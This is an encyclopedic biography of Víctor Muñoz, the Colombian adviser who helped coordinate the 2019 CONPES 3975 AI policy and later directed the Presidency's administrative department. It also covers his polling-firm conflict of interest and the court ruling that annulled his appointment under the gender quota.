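# Víctor Muñoz: Colombian presidential adviser for digital transformation and director of the Presidency's administrative department

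## Education, business career and entry into government

Víctor Manuel Muñoz Rodríguez is a Colombian industrial engineer and technology businessman who worked for President Iván Duque during his 2018 to 2022 term. He first advised the president on innovation and digital transformation, during the years when Colombia adopted its first national policy on artificial intelligence. He then ran the Administrative Department of the Presidency, which has the rank of a ministry. Before 2018 he worked in private companies, mainly in outsourcing and software, and helped found a polling firm. Since leaving office he has returned to business and written about how Latin America should regulate AI.

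| Period | Post |
|---|---|
| Around 2000 to 2018 | Jobs in outsourcing and technology services, including executive posts at Carvajal and Comdata |
| 2013 | Co-founder of the polling firm Guarumo |
| 2018 to February 2021 | Presidential adviser, first for innovation and digital transformation, later for economic affairs and digital transformation |
| 5 February 2021 to 7 August 2022 | Director of the Administrative Department of the Presidency |
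| Since 2022 | Consultant, venture investor and research fellow |

Both of Muñoz's government posts have a published decree of appointment. For most of his business career, the only sources are short biographical notes that institutes and conferences print about their fellows and speakers, which are usually based on text the person supplied.

### The presidency and its advisers

Colombia's president is both head of state and head of government. Because there is no prime minister to run the cabinet, the president's own staff does much of the work of coordinating the ministries. That staff belongs to the Departamento Administrativo de la Presidencia de la República (DAPRE), which gives the president administrative and policy support. An "administrative department" in Colombia ranks beside the ministries, so DAPRE's director has a minister's standing but does not govern a sector such as health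 or transport. The director was formerly called the secretary general of the Presidency, and some English-language notes on Muñoz still use a version of that title.

DAPRE contains the *consejerías*, offices that each coordinate one policy area for the president. A *consejero presidencial*, or presidential adviser, heads each office. Advisers do not run ministries and depend on ministries and agencies to carry out what the president wants, so their influence comes largely from access to the president.

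*Decreto 196 de 2019* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2019) made Muñoz presidential adviser in DAPRE's office for innovation and digital transformation. Duque signed it on 12 February 2019 with Jorge Mario Eastman, then DAPRE's director, using a paragraph of the constitution that covers a broad range of national appointments. Two years later, *Decreto 133 de 2021* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2021) moved Muñoz from heading that office to heading the whole department. Duque made this appointment under the paragraph that lets a president freely appoint and dismiss ministers and the directors of administrative departments, which reflects the post's higher rank. Neither appointment needed a vote in Congress.

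Judging Muñoz's work as adviser depends partly on understanding how Colombia produces policy documents such as CONPES 3975 of 2019, the AI policy linked to his name. CONPES is the National Council for Economic and Social Policy, a body of ministers and other senior officials that the president chairs. The National Planning Department does the council's staff work and drafts its documents with the ministries concerned. A typical document opens with a diagnosis of a problem and ends with an action plan that assigns tasks, deadlines and budgets to named state bodies.

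A CONPES document directs the executive's own agencies, while a law passed by Congress can also bind citizens and companies, and courts apply it. A company that ignored the advice in CONPES 3975 broke no statute, and a later government could replace the policy without asking Congress. Because several institutions share in drafting a CONPES document, it is hard to credit one to any single official.

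### An engineer in the outsourcing trade

Muñoz reportedly comes from Andes, a town in the department of Antioquia, and was in his late thirties when he entered government. The fullest account of his education is a note that INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity institute, published while he was presidential adviser. According to the note, he took a degree in industrial engineering at the Universidad Javeriana and a master's in business administration at the Universidad de los Andes. He also completed a specialisation in the management of telecommunications businesses, which in Colombia is a postgraduate qualification below a master's degree. It is unclear from the note which university awarded it. He later completed an executive leadership programme at Harvard Business School, which is a course for working managers, not a degree. INCIBE gives no years for any of these studies.

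A second note from the same period, *Victor Munoz*, published by the Inter-American Dialogue, a policy institute in Washington, agrees with INCIBE about his business career. The two texts share whole sentences almost word for word, so they very probably come from one original, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than it seems.

Both notes list him as vice president for sales and for business process outsourcing at Carvajal Tecnología y Servicios, the technology arm of the Colombian group Carvajal. He then headed the Latin American business of Comdata, an Italian customer-service multinational. INCIBE gives his title there as regional president and a later Inter-American Dialogue profile gives it as regional director, though the difference may only be one of translation. Other accounts say he was also Latin American director of Digitex, a Spanish customer-service company, but neither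 institute lists that job.

Muñoz's dates of employment are missing for all three companies, but his career appears to have begun in the early 2000s or slightly earlier. The Dialogue credited him with more than 17 years of professional experience while he was presidential adviser, and after leaving government he claimed nearly 25 years in outsourcing and information technology on his own website. The Dialogue lists nine countries where he worked, including Mexico, Guatemala, Brazil and Chile.

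Business process outsourcing (BPO) means paying another company to run a whole routine function, such as an insurer's claims handling. The contractor uses its own staff and software to take customers' calls, scan paperwork, route each case to the person who must approve it and keep the records. The insurer judges the service by measures such as cost per claim or waiting time. To make money, the contractor has to break the work into steps, standardise them and automate what it can.

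Finance Colombia's *After 30% Growth In 2014, Digitex Finds Strong Growth Prospects* is an interview about Digitex's business in Colombia. The interviewer admitted to having associated the company only with call centres, like many people who think of the industry that way, before learning that its services ranged from information technology to workflows and document management. They also discussed insurers that had always done things one way, and the difference between a data centre with a cloud backup and a paper file that someone can lose. According to the Colombian investment agency Invest Pacific, Digitex opened in Cali in 2015 with a technological services unit.

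This background was relevant to the government job, because moving public services online also involves mapping procedures, removing steps and replacing paper with shared records. It less obviously prepared him for AI policy, where the hard questions concern rights, liability and who is accountable for automated decisions. The notes on his years at Carvajal and Comdata don't mention any work on AI.

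According to INCIBE and the Dialogue, he also sat on the boards of Fedesoft, the Colombian software federation, and of the digital industry chamber of ANDI, the country's main business association. Both organisations represent companies with a direct interest in the digital policies he helped coordinate after 2018.

### Start-ups and the founding of Guarumo

Alongside his salaried work, Muñoz put money and time into young companies. Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he is now a faculty associate, describes him as "co-founder and angel investor" of Ecuaciones.com, 1DOC3, Genial, SmartData, Fractal and Guarumo. It does not specify which of the six he helped to start and which he only backed with his own money in return for a share.

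1DOC3, which offers online medical consultations, is the best known of them outside the polling business. His involvement in virtual medical services reportedly goes back to 2014. Aspen Digital's *Víctor Muñoz*, a profile from the Aspen Institute's technology programme, gives a much larger total, crediting him with angel investments in more than 25 start-ups. That figure is recent and the investments are undated, so it does not show how many he held when he joined the government.

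Guarumo is the only company in this list that Aspen Digital separately names Muñoz as co-founding. Its founding date is usually given as 2013. Guarumo says it began as a company for digital communication, analysis and information processing, and does not mention polling at the start. In May 2018, when the firm was publishing national election polls, its Twitter account was still called "guarumoapps".

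Guarumo moved from apps to polling through its methods of collecting answers. According to its website, it first ran surveys over Telegram, Facebook Messenger and web pages, then moved to data capture on mobile devices, chatbots and geolocation. Online surveys of this kind are cheap and fast, but respondents in effect select themselves, and in a country with large rural areas they may differ a good deal from the electorate. The firm now stresses fieldwork and representative samples.

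Muñoz had at least two partners with public roles in the firm. Carlos Ariel Sánchez was a former national registrar, the official whose agency organises Colombia's elections, and Alfonso Portela acted as spokesman.

### The 2018 campaign and the first months in government

Guarumo was polling on the presidential race well before the campaign began. Colombia Focus, a small website with a strong dislike of the left, reported on a survey of 1,285 people from about July 2017. Duque, then a senator for the right-wing Democratic Centre party, led with 17.4%, against 15.8% for Claudia López of the Greens. The gap was well within sampling error, and so too small to show which of them was really ahead. Guarumo also counted the candidates' followers on social media, where the left-wing Gustavo Petro was far ahead, with almost 2.5 million on Twitter.

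By early 2018 Muñoz was appearing in the press as the firm's political analyst. In ALnavío's *El uribista Iván Duque parte como favorito en las presidenciales de Colombia*, a news report on a poll that Guarumo had carried out with the consultancy EcoAnalítica, he said that a second round was certain because Duque was still almost 15 points short of the 50% needed to win outright. The poll had these figures, set here beside the approximate official result of the first round in May:

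| Candidate | Guarumo-EcoAnalítica, early 2018 | First round, 27 May 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Iván Duque | 35.4% | 39% |
| Gustavo Petro | 22% | 25% |
| Sergio Fajardo | 10.4% | 24% |
| Germán Vargas Lleras | 6.9% | 7% |

Muñoz was right about the second round, which Duque won in June. The poll's large error was in underestimating support for Fajardo, the centrist, although it was taken too early to catch a late rise. It also underestimated Duque's share.

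The firm's clients in this period were news organisations. The newspaper *El Tiempo* and the radio station La W commissioned and paid for *Elecciones Presidenciales 2018* (2018), the sixth poll in Guarumo and EcoAnalítica's series.

Some accounts say Muñoz also worked on Duque's campaign as a strategist for polling and data analysis, but this is unconfirmed and there is little evidence for it. The claim fits his skills and how quickly Duque hired him, but it does not appear in the biography on his own website or in those from INCIBE, the Dialogue, Aspen Digital and the Berkman Klein Center. His work as an analyst for Guarumo is documented. If he also advised the campaign while Guarumo was polling the race for the press, he had a conflict of interest that readers of those polls should have known about.

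Muñoz began working for Duque within months of the president's inauguration on 7 August 2018. This appears to have been his first public post, since none of the biographical notes lists an earlier one. His exact starting date is uncertain. The notes that date his entry into government give 2018, and press reports described him as holding the job by November, but the decree naming him presidential adviser took effect only on 12 February 2019. He may have held the position under an earlier act, or under another title until the office was renamed.

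The November reports were about the polling firm Guarumo. Di Salvo (2018) reported in *Poll says Duque not unpopular; director and spokesperson resign*, for the news site Colombia Reports, that the firm had just put the president's approval at 48.5%, with 40.4% disapproving. A week earlier, the rival pollster Invamer had measured his approval at 27.2%. Guarumo found Duque's strongest support in Antioquia and the coffee region, where Invamer found that his support had fallen from 68.5% to 26.1%. Sánchez and Portela resigned. A political analysis website then reported that Muñoz, one of Guarumo's directors, had become Duque's innovation adviser.

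Later polls did not support Guarumo's figure. In December Gallup put Duque's approval at 29%, and Colombia Reports' *Colombia largely rejects Duque half a year after electing him president* (2018) gave a range of 22% to 30% in other surveys. The site wrote that news of the founder's government job had discredited Guarumo's figure almost at once. Sánchez had given a different reason for leaving, saying that he objected to the method and that opinion polls were less dependable than polls of voting intention because opinion is "very fickle". Neither report contains evidence that Muñoz influenced the survey, and a flawed method could have produced the gap on its own. There was a conflict of interest either way, because a serving presidential adviser was reportedly still a director of a company that published the president's approval ratings.

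## Presidential adviser for digital transformation, 2018 to 2021, and Colombia's AI policy

On 8 February 2019, Duque signed *Decreto 179 de 2019* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2019), which reorganised DAPRE and gave it a Consejería for Innovation and Digital Transformation. He appointed Muñoz to head it four days later, so the reorganisation probably explains why the formal appointment came after the press reports.

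### An office defined twice in one year

Decree 179 gave the office 17 functions. Most were to advise, recommend or coordinate, and none mentioned artificial intelligence. Muñoz advised the president on innovation, entrepreneurship and the use of technology in government and business. He spoke for the government on the digital economy, coordinated the agencies that worked on electronic commerce, and followed the digital agenda of the OECD, the organisation of mostly rich countries that Colombia was then joining. His strongest power was to issue guidelines for public spending on technology.

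This version of the office lasted less than eight months. On 4 October 2019, *Decreto 1784 de 2019* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2019) replaced it with a Consejería for Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, which had 11 functions. The new office appears to have combined Muñoz's with one for economic and strategic affairs. A 2018 presidential directive required such reorganisations to cost nothing or save money, so the wider remit did not bring DAPRE a larger budget.

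| Matter | Decree 179, February 2019 | Decree 1784, October 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Superiors | President and DAPRE's director | President and his chief of staff |
| Digital ecosystem of agencies and companies | Leads its development | Advises on its development |
| Interministerial commission on the digital economy | Leads it | Not listed |
| Public spending on technology | Issues guidelines | Issues guidelines together with the competent agencies |
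| Regulation and deregulation for the digital economy | Coordinates with the competent agencies | Not listed |
| Economic policy | Not listed | Advises, writes economic reports, supports the creative industries |

On paper, Muñoz gained economic work and lost some authority over digital matters. He also gained an explicit role in formulating policy on digital transformation and the "fourth industrial revolution", a popular name at the time for AI, robotics and connected devices. The council adopted the AI policy five weeks after this decree, so much of the drafting must have happened under the earlier one.

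A third version followed in 2021, after Muñoz became DAPRE's director. Duque abolished the economic and digital office and merged its work with that of the office that monitored whether ministries met the president's priorities. The adviser in charge of the merged office reported to DAPRE's director, so Muñoz again oversaw digital policy.

### Was he the first government CIO?

Profiles of Muñoz call him Colombia's first government chief information officer (CIO), a title neither decree uses for his office. Some of the functions in Decree 179 resemble a CIO's job, particularly the guidelines on technology spending and the advice on how agencies' systems should fit together.

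The word "first" is harder to defend, because María Isabel Mejía, a vice-minister in the information and communications technology (ICT) ministry under the previous president, Juan Manuel Santos, reportedly already went by the title of Colombia's CIO. The government had also set out a strategy for online services in a 2008 decree, revised it in 2012 and 2015, and replaced it with a digital government policy in 2018, before Duque took office. The ICT ministry remained responsible for writing the digital government manual that agencies follow.

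Muñoz may have been the first person to do this work from the president's own staff. Working there gave him better access to the president than a vice-minister had, but the ministry still had the larger budget and most of the programmes.

### The policy of November 2019

The council adopted CONPES 3975 on 8 November 2019. According to CONPES's *Política Nacional para la Transformación Digital e Inteligencia Artificial* (2019), Colombia had fallen from 49th in 2014 to 58th of 63 countries in 2019 in a ranking of digital competitiveness, and from 31st in 2010 to 61st in 2018 in the United Nations index of electronic government.

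The policy gave four causes: barriers to adopting digital technology, too little innovation based on it, a shortage of skilled people and a lack of preparation for AI. Its most detailed evidence was on companies. In a 2017 ICT ministry survey of 3,011 firms, 66% had no person or unit responsible for information technology, and most of those said their business did not need one. Only 2% used robotics and automation. In a separate survey by the business association ANDI, 74.1% of companies named their own culture as an obstacle.

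The case for AI had weaker evidence. The policy cited an estimate that AI could bring economic growth of at least 4.5% a year for ten years, without discussing its assumptions. It also cited an automation-readiness index that ranked Colombia 19th of 25 countries.

The four objectives matched the four causes, and the action plan had 63 actions. The government expected the plan to take five years and cost about 121,619 million pesos, roughly 36 million US dollars at the time. The last actions were due in December 2022 and a closing report in June 2023, so the five years are 2019 through 2023. The cost was an indicative estimate, and each agency had to find the money within its own budget.

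CONPES 3975 also set 14 principles for AI, which lean heavily towards building a market. Colombia was to become a "laboratory" for an AI market, the state was to be a large customer, and regulators had to show evidence that intervention was needed before they restricted AI. One principle covered ethics and security, while others dealt with inclusion and the effects on jobs. The drafters wanted to protect people without regulating too much. Few Colombian companies used AI then, so it made sense to worry about deterring them. The drawback was that anyone who wanted a new safeguard had to prove the need for it, in a country that had little data on how its agencies and companies used AI.

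### Who was responsible for what

The cover of CONPES 3975 lists the National Planning Department, the ICT ministry and DAPRE. Only the first two formally recommended the policy to the council. The opening pages name the president, the vice-president, the ministers and the planning department's senior officials, but not Muñoz. The summary lists his office among the bodies whose participation the policy would require.

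The action plan gives tasks to "the Presidency", which is DAPRE's legal short name, and does not specify which of its offices should carry them out. The digital tasks most likely went to Muñoz. Of the 63 actions, the Presidency led six alone, and all six began in January 2020. The part of the plan devoted to AI and related technologies has 21 actions, divided as follows:

| Lead body | Actions led | Examples |
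|---|---|---|
| ICT ministry | 6 | Ethical framework and data infrastructure, both with the Presidency |
| National Planning Department | 5 | Cybersecurity policy, with the Presidency; report on rules affecting the AI market |
| Presidency | 3 | Help for regulators that set up AI trials; two tasks for the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution |
| Colciencias, the science agency | 3 | Research funding; recruitment of foreign experts |
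| Trade, labour and education ministries and the training service SENA | 1 each | Study of AI's effect on jobs; teacher training |

The Presidency had a supporting or joint role in eight more of these actions, which brings its total to 11 of 21. This broad coordinating role fits the functions in the decrees. Its share of the money was small, at an estimated 1,884 million pesos, or 1.5% of the total. The ICT ministry's actions accounted for 40,239 million pesos, about a third of the total, and the education ministry's apparently for 55,424 million.

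The tasks that the Presidency led alone were mostly about regulation and investment. It was to coordinate regulatory "sandboxes" in sectors including finance, health, agriculture and technology for government. In a sandbox, a regulator lets companies test a new product under supervision before the ordinary rules fully apply. The Presidency also had to set criteria for a public fund that invests in venture capital, and choose which digital projects across the ministries to prioritize.

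Muñoz therefore deserves credit for helping to shape and coordinate Colombia's first national AI policy, but calling him its author would overstate his role, because two other institutions proposed it and more than a dozen carried it out. How much of the text came from his office is unknown.

### The ethical framework

CONPES 3975 ordered an ethical framework to guide how people in Colombia design, develop, use and evaluate AI systems. The action plan assigned this task jointly to the ICT ministry and the Presidency, but in the closing recommendations the council asked only the ministry to do it. Work was to run from January to November 2020.

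The instructions required the framework to follow the OECD's AI principles, which Colombia had adopted in May 2019, and to deal separately with the ethics of data, of algorithms and of the people who build and use the technology. It had to cover at least justice, transparency, freedom, responsibility, inclusion and human rights, and to include "specific and concrete" mechanisms for putting each principle into practice.

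A discussion draft of the framework reportedly circulated in August 2020. Its main author was Armando Guío, a lawyer working as a consultant, and Muñoz is not usually listed as an author on the final version. CONPES's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2025), known as CONPES 4144, dates publication to March 2021. That was four months late and about a month after Muñoz became DAPRE's director. Other accounts give later dates in 2021, perhaps because the text went through several versions. Muñoz was still adviser during most of the work on the framework.

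The final text reportedly has nine principles, including transparency, privacy, human control of decisions, non-discrimination and priority for the rights of children. It proposes tools such as assessments and audits of algorithms, risk management and internal codes of conduct. It also makes recommendations specifically for public bodies.

None of this created a duty that a citizen could enforce in court. For instance, an agency that bought a system for deciding who receives a benefit could skip the audit without legally breaching the framework. People harmed by the system would have to rely on other laws, such as Colombia's 2012 data protection statute. In 2022 the government repeated some of the framework's mechanisms in Decree 1263, which sets guidelines and standards for digital transformation in public bodies. This gave those mechanisms a firmer legal basis in the public sector but did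 not change private companies' obligations.

The most damaging criticism came from the government's own CONPES 4144, which reported that by 2025 the state still had no tools to encourage, verify or measure the use of the framework's mechanisms. This problem is separate from the framework's lack of legal force. A voluntary code can work if someone publishes which agencies follow it, because those that don't then have to explain why. Without such checks, nobody can tell whether the framework changed how any system was built.

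There is a reasonable case for starting with guidance, which the government could issue in about a year and revise without going to Congress. In 2020 the government had little experience of which uses of AI would cause harm in Colombia, and a statute written then would not have covered generative AI any more than the framework did. But the advantage of guidance is that it can change quickly, and in 2025 the planning department and its partners were still describing the 2021 text as overtaken by generative AI.

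The consultation's design also had a weakness. CONPES 3975 called for working groups with scientists and academics and for consensus between sectors, but its ethics principle named only the private sector and expert researchers as people who should help build the rules, not civil society organisations or the people whom automated decisions would affect. A separate action required the ICT ministry to identify groups that AI might marginalise and write standards for including them, but that work was not due until December 2021, more than a year after the framework. For the 2025 policy, the government held over 15 working sessions with 150 representatives, including civil society organisations and citizens, and collected more than 200 proposals.

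### Other projects of the period

Several projects that profiles associate with Muñoz also appear in the 2019 policy, where other bodies often had the lead.

The project in which the Presidency had the clearest responsibility was the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a partnership with the World Economic Forum that opened in Medellín in 2019. The trade ministry had to write a plan for the centre by the end of that year. The Presidency then had until May 2021 to establish the centre as a source of policy on AI, and until October 2020 to arrange a council of international experts to advise it.

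The trade ministry and its business growth agency, iNNpulsa, were responsible for C-Emprende, a campus for start-ups, and had from November 2019 to March 2020 to get it running. Colombia Compra Eficiente, the state procurement agency, was responsible for technology purchasing agreements, which let public bodies buy cloud services on terms negotiated in advance. It and the ICT ministry had until September 2020 to update them. Muñoz could issue guidelines on technology spending, but he had no authority to sign the agreements.

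The pandemic gave Muñoz a more visible role as one of the officials who explained CoronApp, the government's COVID-19 app, to the press. The app appeared in March 2020 under the National Institute of Health. Users reported symptoms through it, and the government also tried to record contacts between phones but reportedly withdrew that feature within weeks because of technical problems. Fundación Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, criticised the app's security and the amount of personal data it collected. Airline passengers reportedly had to use it for a time, which weakened the argument that people had handed over their data freely. During this period, the Presidency was helping to prepare an ethical framework that included privacy among its principles.

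In 2020 Apolitical, a learning network for public servants, included Muñoz in its "Agile 50", a list of people it considered influential in making government more adaptable. The listing is evidence of his international reputation, but it was not an evaluation of the policies, most of which were less than a year old.

### Results by 2025

The 2019 policy ended in 2022, and CONPES 4144 replaced it on 14 February 2025 under President Gustavo Petro, who had lost to Duque in 2018. In CONPES 4144, Petro's government called the earlier policy a significant advance and the first in Colombia to recognise AI as a technology that speeds up digital transformation, praise that carries some weight because it came from a political rival. The government also concluded that Colombia still had low capacity to research, develop and adopt AI, though a government launching a new policy has a reason to stress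 what the last one left undone.

PNUD, the United Nations Development Programme under its Spanish initials, assessed the country's readiness for AI in 2024 and gave it 3.4 out of 5. It combined a survey, answered mostly by public servants, with interviews, documents and international indices. Its scores varied widely:

| Area | Score out of 5 |
|---|---|
| Data | 4.3 |
| Infrastructure | 3.7 |
| Skills | 3.6 |
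| Innovation | 3.1 |
| Funding for AI research and development | 2.6 |
| Regulation favourable to AI | 2.4 |

The assessment has no matching score for 2019, so it cannot show how much difference the policy made. Much of the strength in data, the highest-scoring area, also comes from other measures, including the 2012 data protection law and a big data policy that the council approved in 2018. CONPES 3975 helped continue the big data policy by ordering the ICT ministry and the Presidency to carry out its data infrastructure part.

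Colciencias was supposed to open a permanent line of funding for AI research by June 2020. Four years later, PNUD found that only 8% of the people surveyed knew of any funding for AI researchers. Most respondents were public servants, who might not follow research grants, but the researchers interviewed also said funding was hard to obtain. The education ministry had until September 2022 to design curriculum guidelines with an emphasis on AI. PNUD found that in 2024 the national school curricula covered information technology but still had no AI content. Muñoz's office did not lead either task.

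The sandboxes are a better test of his own work, because the Presidency was responsible for coordinating them. The data protection authority ran one on privacy in AI systems between 2021 and 2022 and used the results in guidelines it issued in 2024, but it is unclear how much the Presidency contributed. The wider programme seems to have fallen short. The Presidency should have covered finance, health, agriculture and government technology by the end of 2021, but these four sectors were among those for which the ICT ministry announced plans for ten sandboxes in October 2023.

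A presidential adviser's main purpose is coordination, but that coordination did not become a lasting institution. In 2023 Petro's government set up an informal AI group made up of the Presidency, the planning department and three ministries, and two years later Colombia still had no formal system for governing AI. The new policy, CONPES 4144, puts the ICT and science ministries in the lead. It has 106 actions up to 2030 and an estimated cost of 479,273 million pesos, nearly four times the 2019 figure before adjusting for inflation.

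## Director of the Presidency's administrative department, 2021 to 2022

Muñoz became director after the defence minister, Carlos Holmes Trujillo, died in late January 2021 of pneumonia that followed COVID-19. On 2 February Duque moved Diego Molano, then DAPRE's director, to the defence ministry, according to *Colombia* (2021), a report by the Ecuadorian news site Primicias. The newspapers *El Tiempo* and *El Colombiano* reported the same day that Muñoz would take Molano's place. The change became formal on 5 February, when Duque accepted Molano's resignation and signed Decree 133 in Cartagena.

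The decree gives no reason for choosing Muñoz. He had worked on the president's staff for more than two years, so Duque could fill the post at once with someone who knew the office. An encyclopedia article, *Víctor Manuel Muñoz*, cites a March 2021 press profile whose headline described his rise from start-ups to the height of power in the palace. According to the article, his term ended on 7 August 2022, the day Petro became president, and Mauricio Lizcano succeeded him.

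### A court annuls the appointment

A week after Duque signed the decree, 13 plaintiffs sued to annul it. They argued in *Medio de control de nulidad electoral contra el Decreto 133* (Guzmán Rodríguez, Albarracín Caballero and Chaparro, 2021) that the appointment broke Law 581 of 2000, which requires women to hold at least 30% of the state's top decision-making posts. The Constitutional Court had ruled that the quota applies separately to each category of post, such as ministries or administrative departments. Colombia had six administrative departments, so women had to head at least two, since 30% of six is 1.8. Susana Correa, at the social welfare department, was the only woman heading one.

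Muñoz's lawyer and the Presidency replied that the president's chief of cabinet, a woman, also held a top post. By their count, women held two of seven posts, and 30% of seven is 2.1, which they rounded down to two. They also argued that the case no longer had a purpose, because in August 2021 Duque had appointed a woman, Alejandra Botero, to head the National Planning Department.

An administrative tribunal annulled Muñoz's appointment on 9 June 2022, and the Consejo de Estado, Colombia's highest administrative court, upheld the ruling on 29 September (*Sentencia de segunda instancia*, 2022). The judges found that the chief of cabinet did not belong to the same category as the department heads. Counting her would have brought the share to only two posts out of seven, or 28.6%, still below the minimum. Botero's later appointment did not end the case because Muñoz had already been exercising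 the powers of the post.

By then Muñoz had been out of office for seven weeks. The courts had spent the first four months deciding which of them should hear the case, and the tribunal had refused to suspend the appointment in the meantime. Araújo Oñate, one of the judges, wrote a separate opinion, *Aclaración de voto*, about the speed of such proceedings. The president was responsible for meeting the quota, and the plaintiffs did not complain about Muñoz's qualifications or conduct.

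### What the director does

Decree 1784 of 2019 put two people in charge of DAPRE, the director and the chief of cabinet, who is the president's chief of staff. Duque changed the division of work between them several times, most recently for Muñoz's term in *Decreto 1185 de 2021* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2021), which he signed on 30 September. After that, the posts compared as follows:

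| Matter | Director of DAPRE | Chief of cabinet | Presidential adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Represents DAPRE in law and signs its contracts | Shares the direction of DAPRE | Heads one office within DAPRE |
| Main work | Runs the department and follows up the government's targets | Manages the president's agenda and relations with Congress and parties | Advises on and coordinates one policy area |
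| Offices supervised | Legal secretariat, peace commissioner and six consejerías | Five consejerías, military household, presidential security and speeches | Own staff |
| Cabinet and CONPES meetings | Attends permanently | Attends permanently | No permanent place |

The director approved DAPRE's draft operating and investment budgets and its monthly cash plan. He also appointed any staff whom the president did not appoint himself. He could not enlarge the department on his own authority; the finance minister also signed the decree that amended its staff plan in September 2021 (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2021).

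The director guided the planning of the five agencies attached to the Presidency and checked their progress. The agencies dealt with disaster risk, the reintegration of former combatants, the renewal of areas affected by the conflict, international cooperation and state property.

His broadest power, under Decree 1784, was to give ministers guidelines on managing government policy and to check whether they met the government's targets. A director could therefore be involved in almost any presidential priority while a ministry kept the legal responsibility, the money and the field staff. A director's contribution is easy to overstate for this reason, though it may have been large.

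In the quota case, Muñoz's lawyer argued that the chief of cabinet ranked at least as high as the director. The Consejo de Estado disagreed and called the director the department's highest authority. The lawyer had an obvious reason to make this argument, but it had some basis in practice, because whoever controls the president's diary and dealings with Congress has a lot of influence.

Some of Muñoz's profiles call him "general secretary", a translation of the director's older title. That title goes back to a 1956 decree that turned the Presidency's General Secretariat into an administrative department (DAPRE). A 1976 decree gave the secretary general a minister's rank and pay and made him head of DAPRE. Muñoz's decree of appointment calls him director, but Petro's government revived the older title alongside the newer one in *Decreto 2647 de 2022* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia,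 2022), so the translation is defensible. Muñoz's website overstates the title as "General Secretary of the Republic of Colombia", since the post belongs to the Presidency.

### COVID-19 vaccination

The European Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank where Muñoz has been a visiting fellow, says that, as director, he led work on vaccination, economic reactivation and the implementation of the peace agreements. His own website describes him as having "spearheaded" all three.

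The health ministry was legally responsible for vaccination. It set the order in which people became eligible, while local health authorities, insurers and clinics organised the injections. The government adopted the national vaccination plan by decree in late January 2021, about a week before Muñoz's appointment, so he did not design the original plan as DAPRE's director, although he may have contributed to the preparations as an adviser. The first injections were given in mid-February.

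DAPRE had two links to the programme. The first was the disaster risk agency, which was attached to the Presidency but had its own director. It reportedly handled vaccine purchases through a fund it managed. The second was the monitoring of the government's priorities, described in *Bullets resumen informe de empalme* (2022), the outgoing government's summary of DAPRE's work for its successors, published by Duque's party, Centro Democrático. "Mass vaccination and health for all" was the first of five priorities that the Presidency tracked with indicators and regular follow-up. The merged digital office, which reported to Muñoz, did the tracking.

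This is good evidence that Muñoz supervised the monitoring of the programme. Monitoring from the president's office can matter a great deal when a programme depends on several ministries, because someone has to settle disputes between them and chase late decisions. But the evidence does not show that he led the programme, which decisions he made, or which delays he removed.

### Economic reactivation

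Several government bodies shared responsibility for the economic recovery. The finance ministry controlled the budget, the planning department coordinated policy and each ministry ran its own programmes. The government's recovery strategy, *Compromiso por Colombia* ("Commitment to Colombia"), covered jobs, clean growth, health, the countryside and peace, and support for poor people.

Muñoz's claim is stronger here than on vaccination, because DAPRE's office for competitiveness and public-private management was the strategy's technical secretariat, which coordinated the participants and followed up on their projects. The office had its own presidential adviser, who reported to the director. It also worked with the vice-presidency on a separate set of 22 agreements with business sectors, which contained more than 900 commitments.

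According to Centro Democrático, the strategy had 525 projects, of which 32% were complete and the rest under way by the end of Duque's term. The government credited the projects with more than 2 million direct and indirect jobs and over 100 trillion pesos of public and private investment. These figures are weak evidence of what the strategy achieved, because they come from the government that ran it and some of the projects and jobs might have existed without it. They are even weaker evidence of what Muñoz achieved, since the secretariat coordinated projects that other bodies paid for and carried out.

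According to the summary, DAPRE set up and led a national supply group in 2021 to keep medicines, oxygen, fuel, food and other essential goods moving. The group brought together the health, transport, defence, trade, agriculture and mining ministries, the family welfare institute, the army and the police. It worked from the offices of the traffic police, where officials could see which roads were open. The timing and location suggest it was a response to the road blockades during the protests of April to June 2021. DAPRE also led the writing of a technical manual for the bodies involved.

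As director, Muñoz was responsible for that work, though it is unclear how much he was personally involved. A separate office of the Presidency, the regional affairs office, answered to the chief of cabinet and coordinated 39 rounds of dialogue with the protesters' regions. The government said 24 of them led to main transport routes reopening.

### The peace agreement

The 2016 agreement with the FARC, then Colombia's largest guerrilla group, makes the national government responsible for carrying it out. The agreement covers rural reform, political participation, the end of the conflict, illegal drugs and victims' rights, so the work involves many ministries and agencies.

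Within DAPRE, the office for stabilisation and consolidation coordinated implementation. Emilio Archila had headed it since August 2018, two and a half years before Muñoz became director. Archila also co-wrote the main official account of this policy, *Paz con Legalidad* (Duque Márquez and Archila Peñalosa, 2022).

The director oversaw Archila's office and that of the high commissioner for peace. He also oversaw the planning of two agencies attached to the Presidency, one for former combatants and one for the renewal of rural areas. The rural agency coordinated development programmes covering 170 municipalities, more than 6 million inhabitants and over 32,000 local proposals.

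Muñoz was therefore the administrative superior of several officials who carried out the agreement, but this was different from leading its implementation. Archila has the better claim to have led the day-to-day coordination, and Duque was politically responsible for the results.

In *10 realidades de la Paz con Legalidad* (2021), the Colombian government reported 9.8 trillion pesos for implementation in 2020 and expected 10.7 trillion (just under 3 billion US dollars) in 2021. These totals cover the whole state, and only part of the money went through the fund described below.

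### The Fondo Colombia en Paz

President Santos created the Fondo Colombia en Paz in April 2017 with *Decreto Ley 691 de 2017* (Presidencia de la República de Colombia, 2017). It is a trust that belongs to DAPRE, has no administrative structure of its own and was meant to last ten years. One or more state-owned trust companies manage the money. The fund's contracts fall under private law, though they must still respect public principles such as equality and transparency. Santos's government chose this arrangement because it considered ordinary public procedures too slow for urgent commitments to former combatants and conflict areas. As a result, some of the usual checks on public contracting do not apply.

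The fund can receive money from the national budget, royalties on natural resources, foreign donors and private contributors, and keeps it in separate sub-accounts, each with its own purpose. A board of seven approves the plans and projects, creates or closes sub-accounts and chooses an executive director. The president appoints all seven members and decides who chairs the board. Once the board has approved a project, an authorised official commits the money, and the relevant specialised agency directs the work. For example, the sub-account for replacing illegal crops pays for food aid, farming projects and technical help for families, under the direction of the rural renewal agency.

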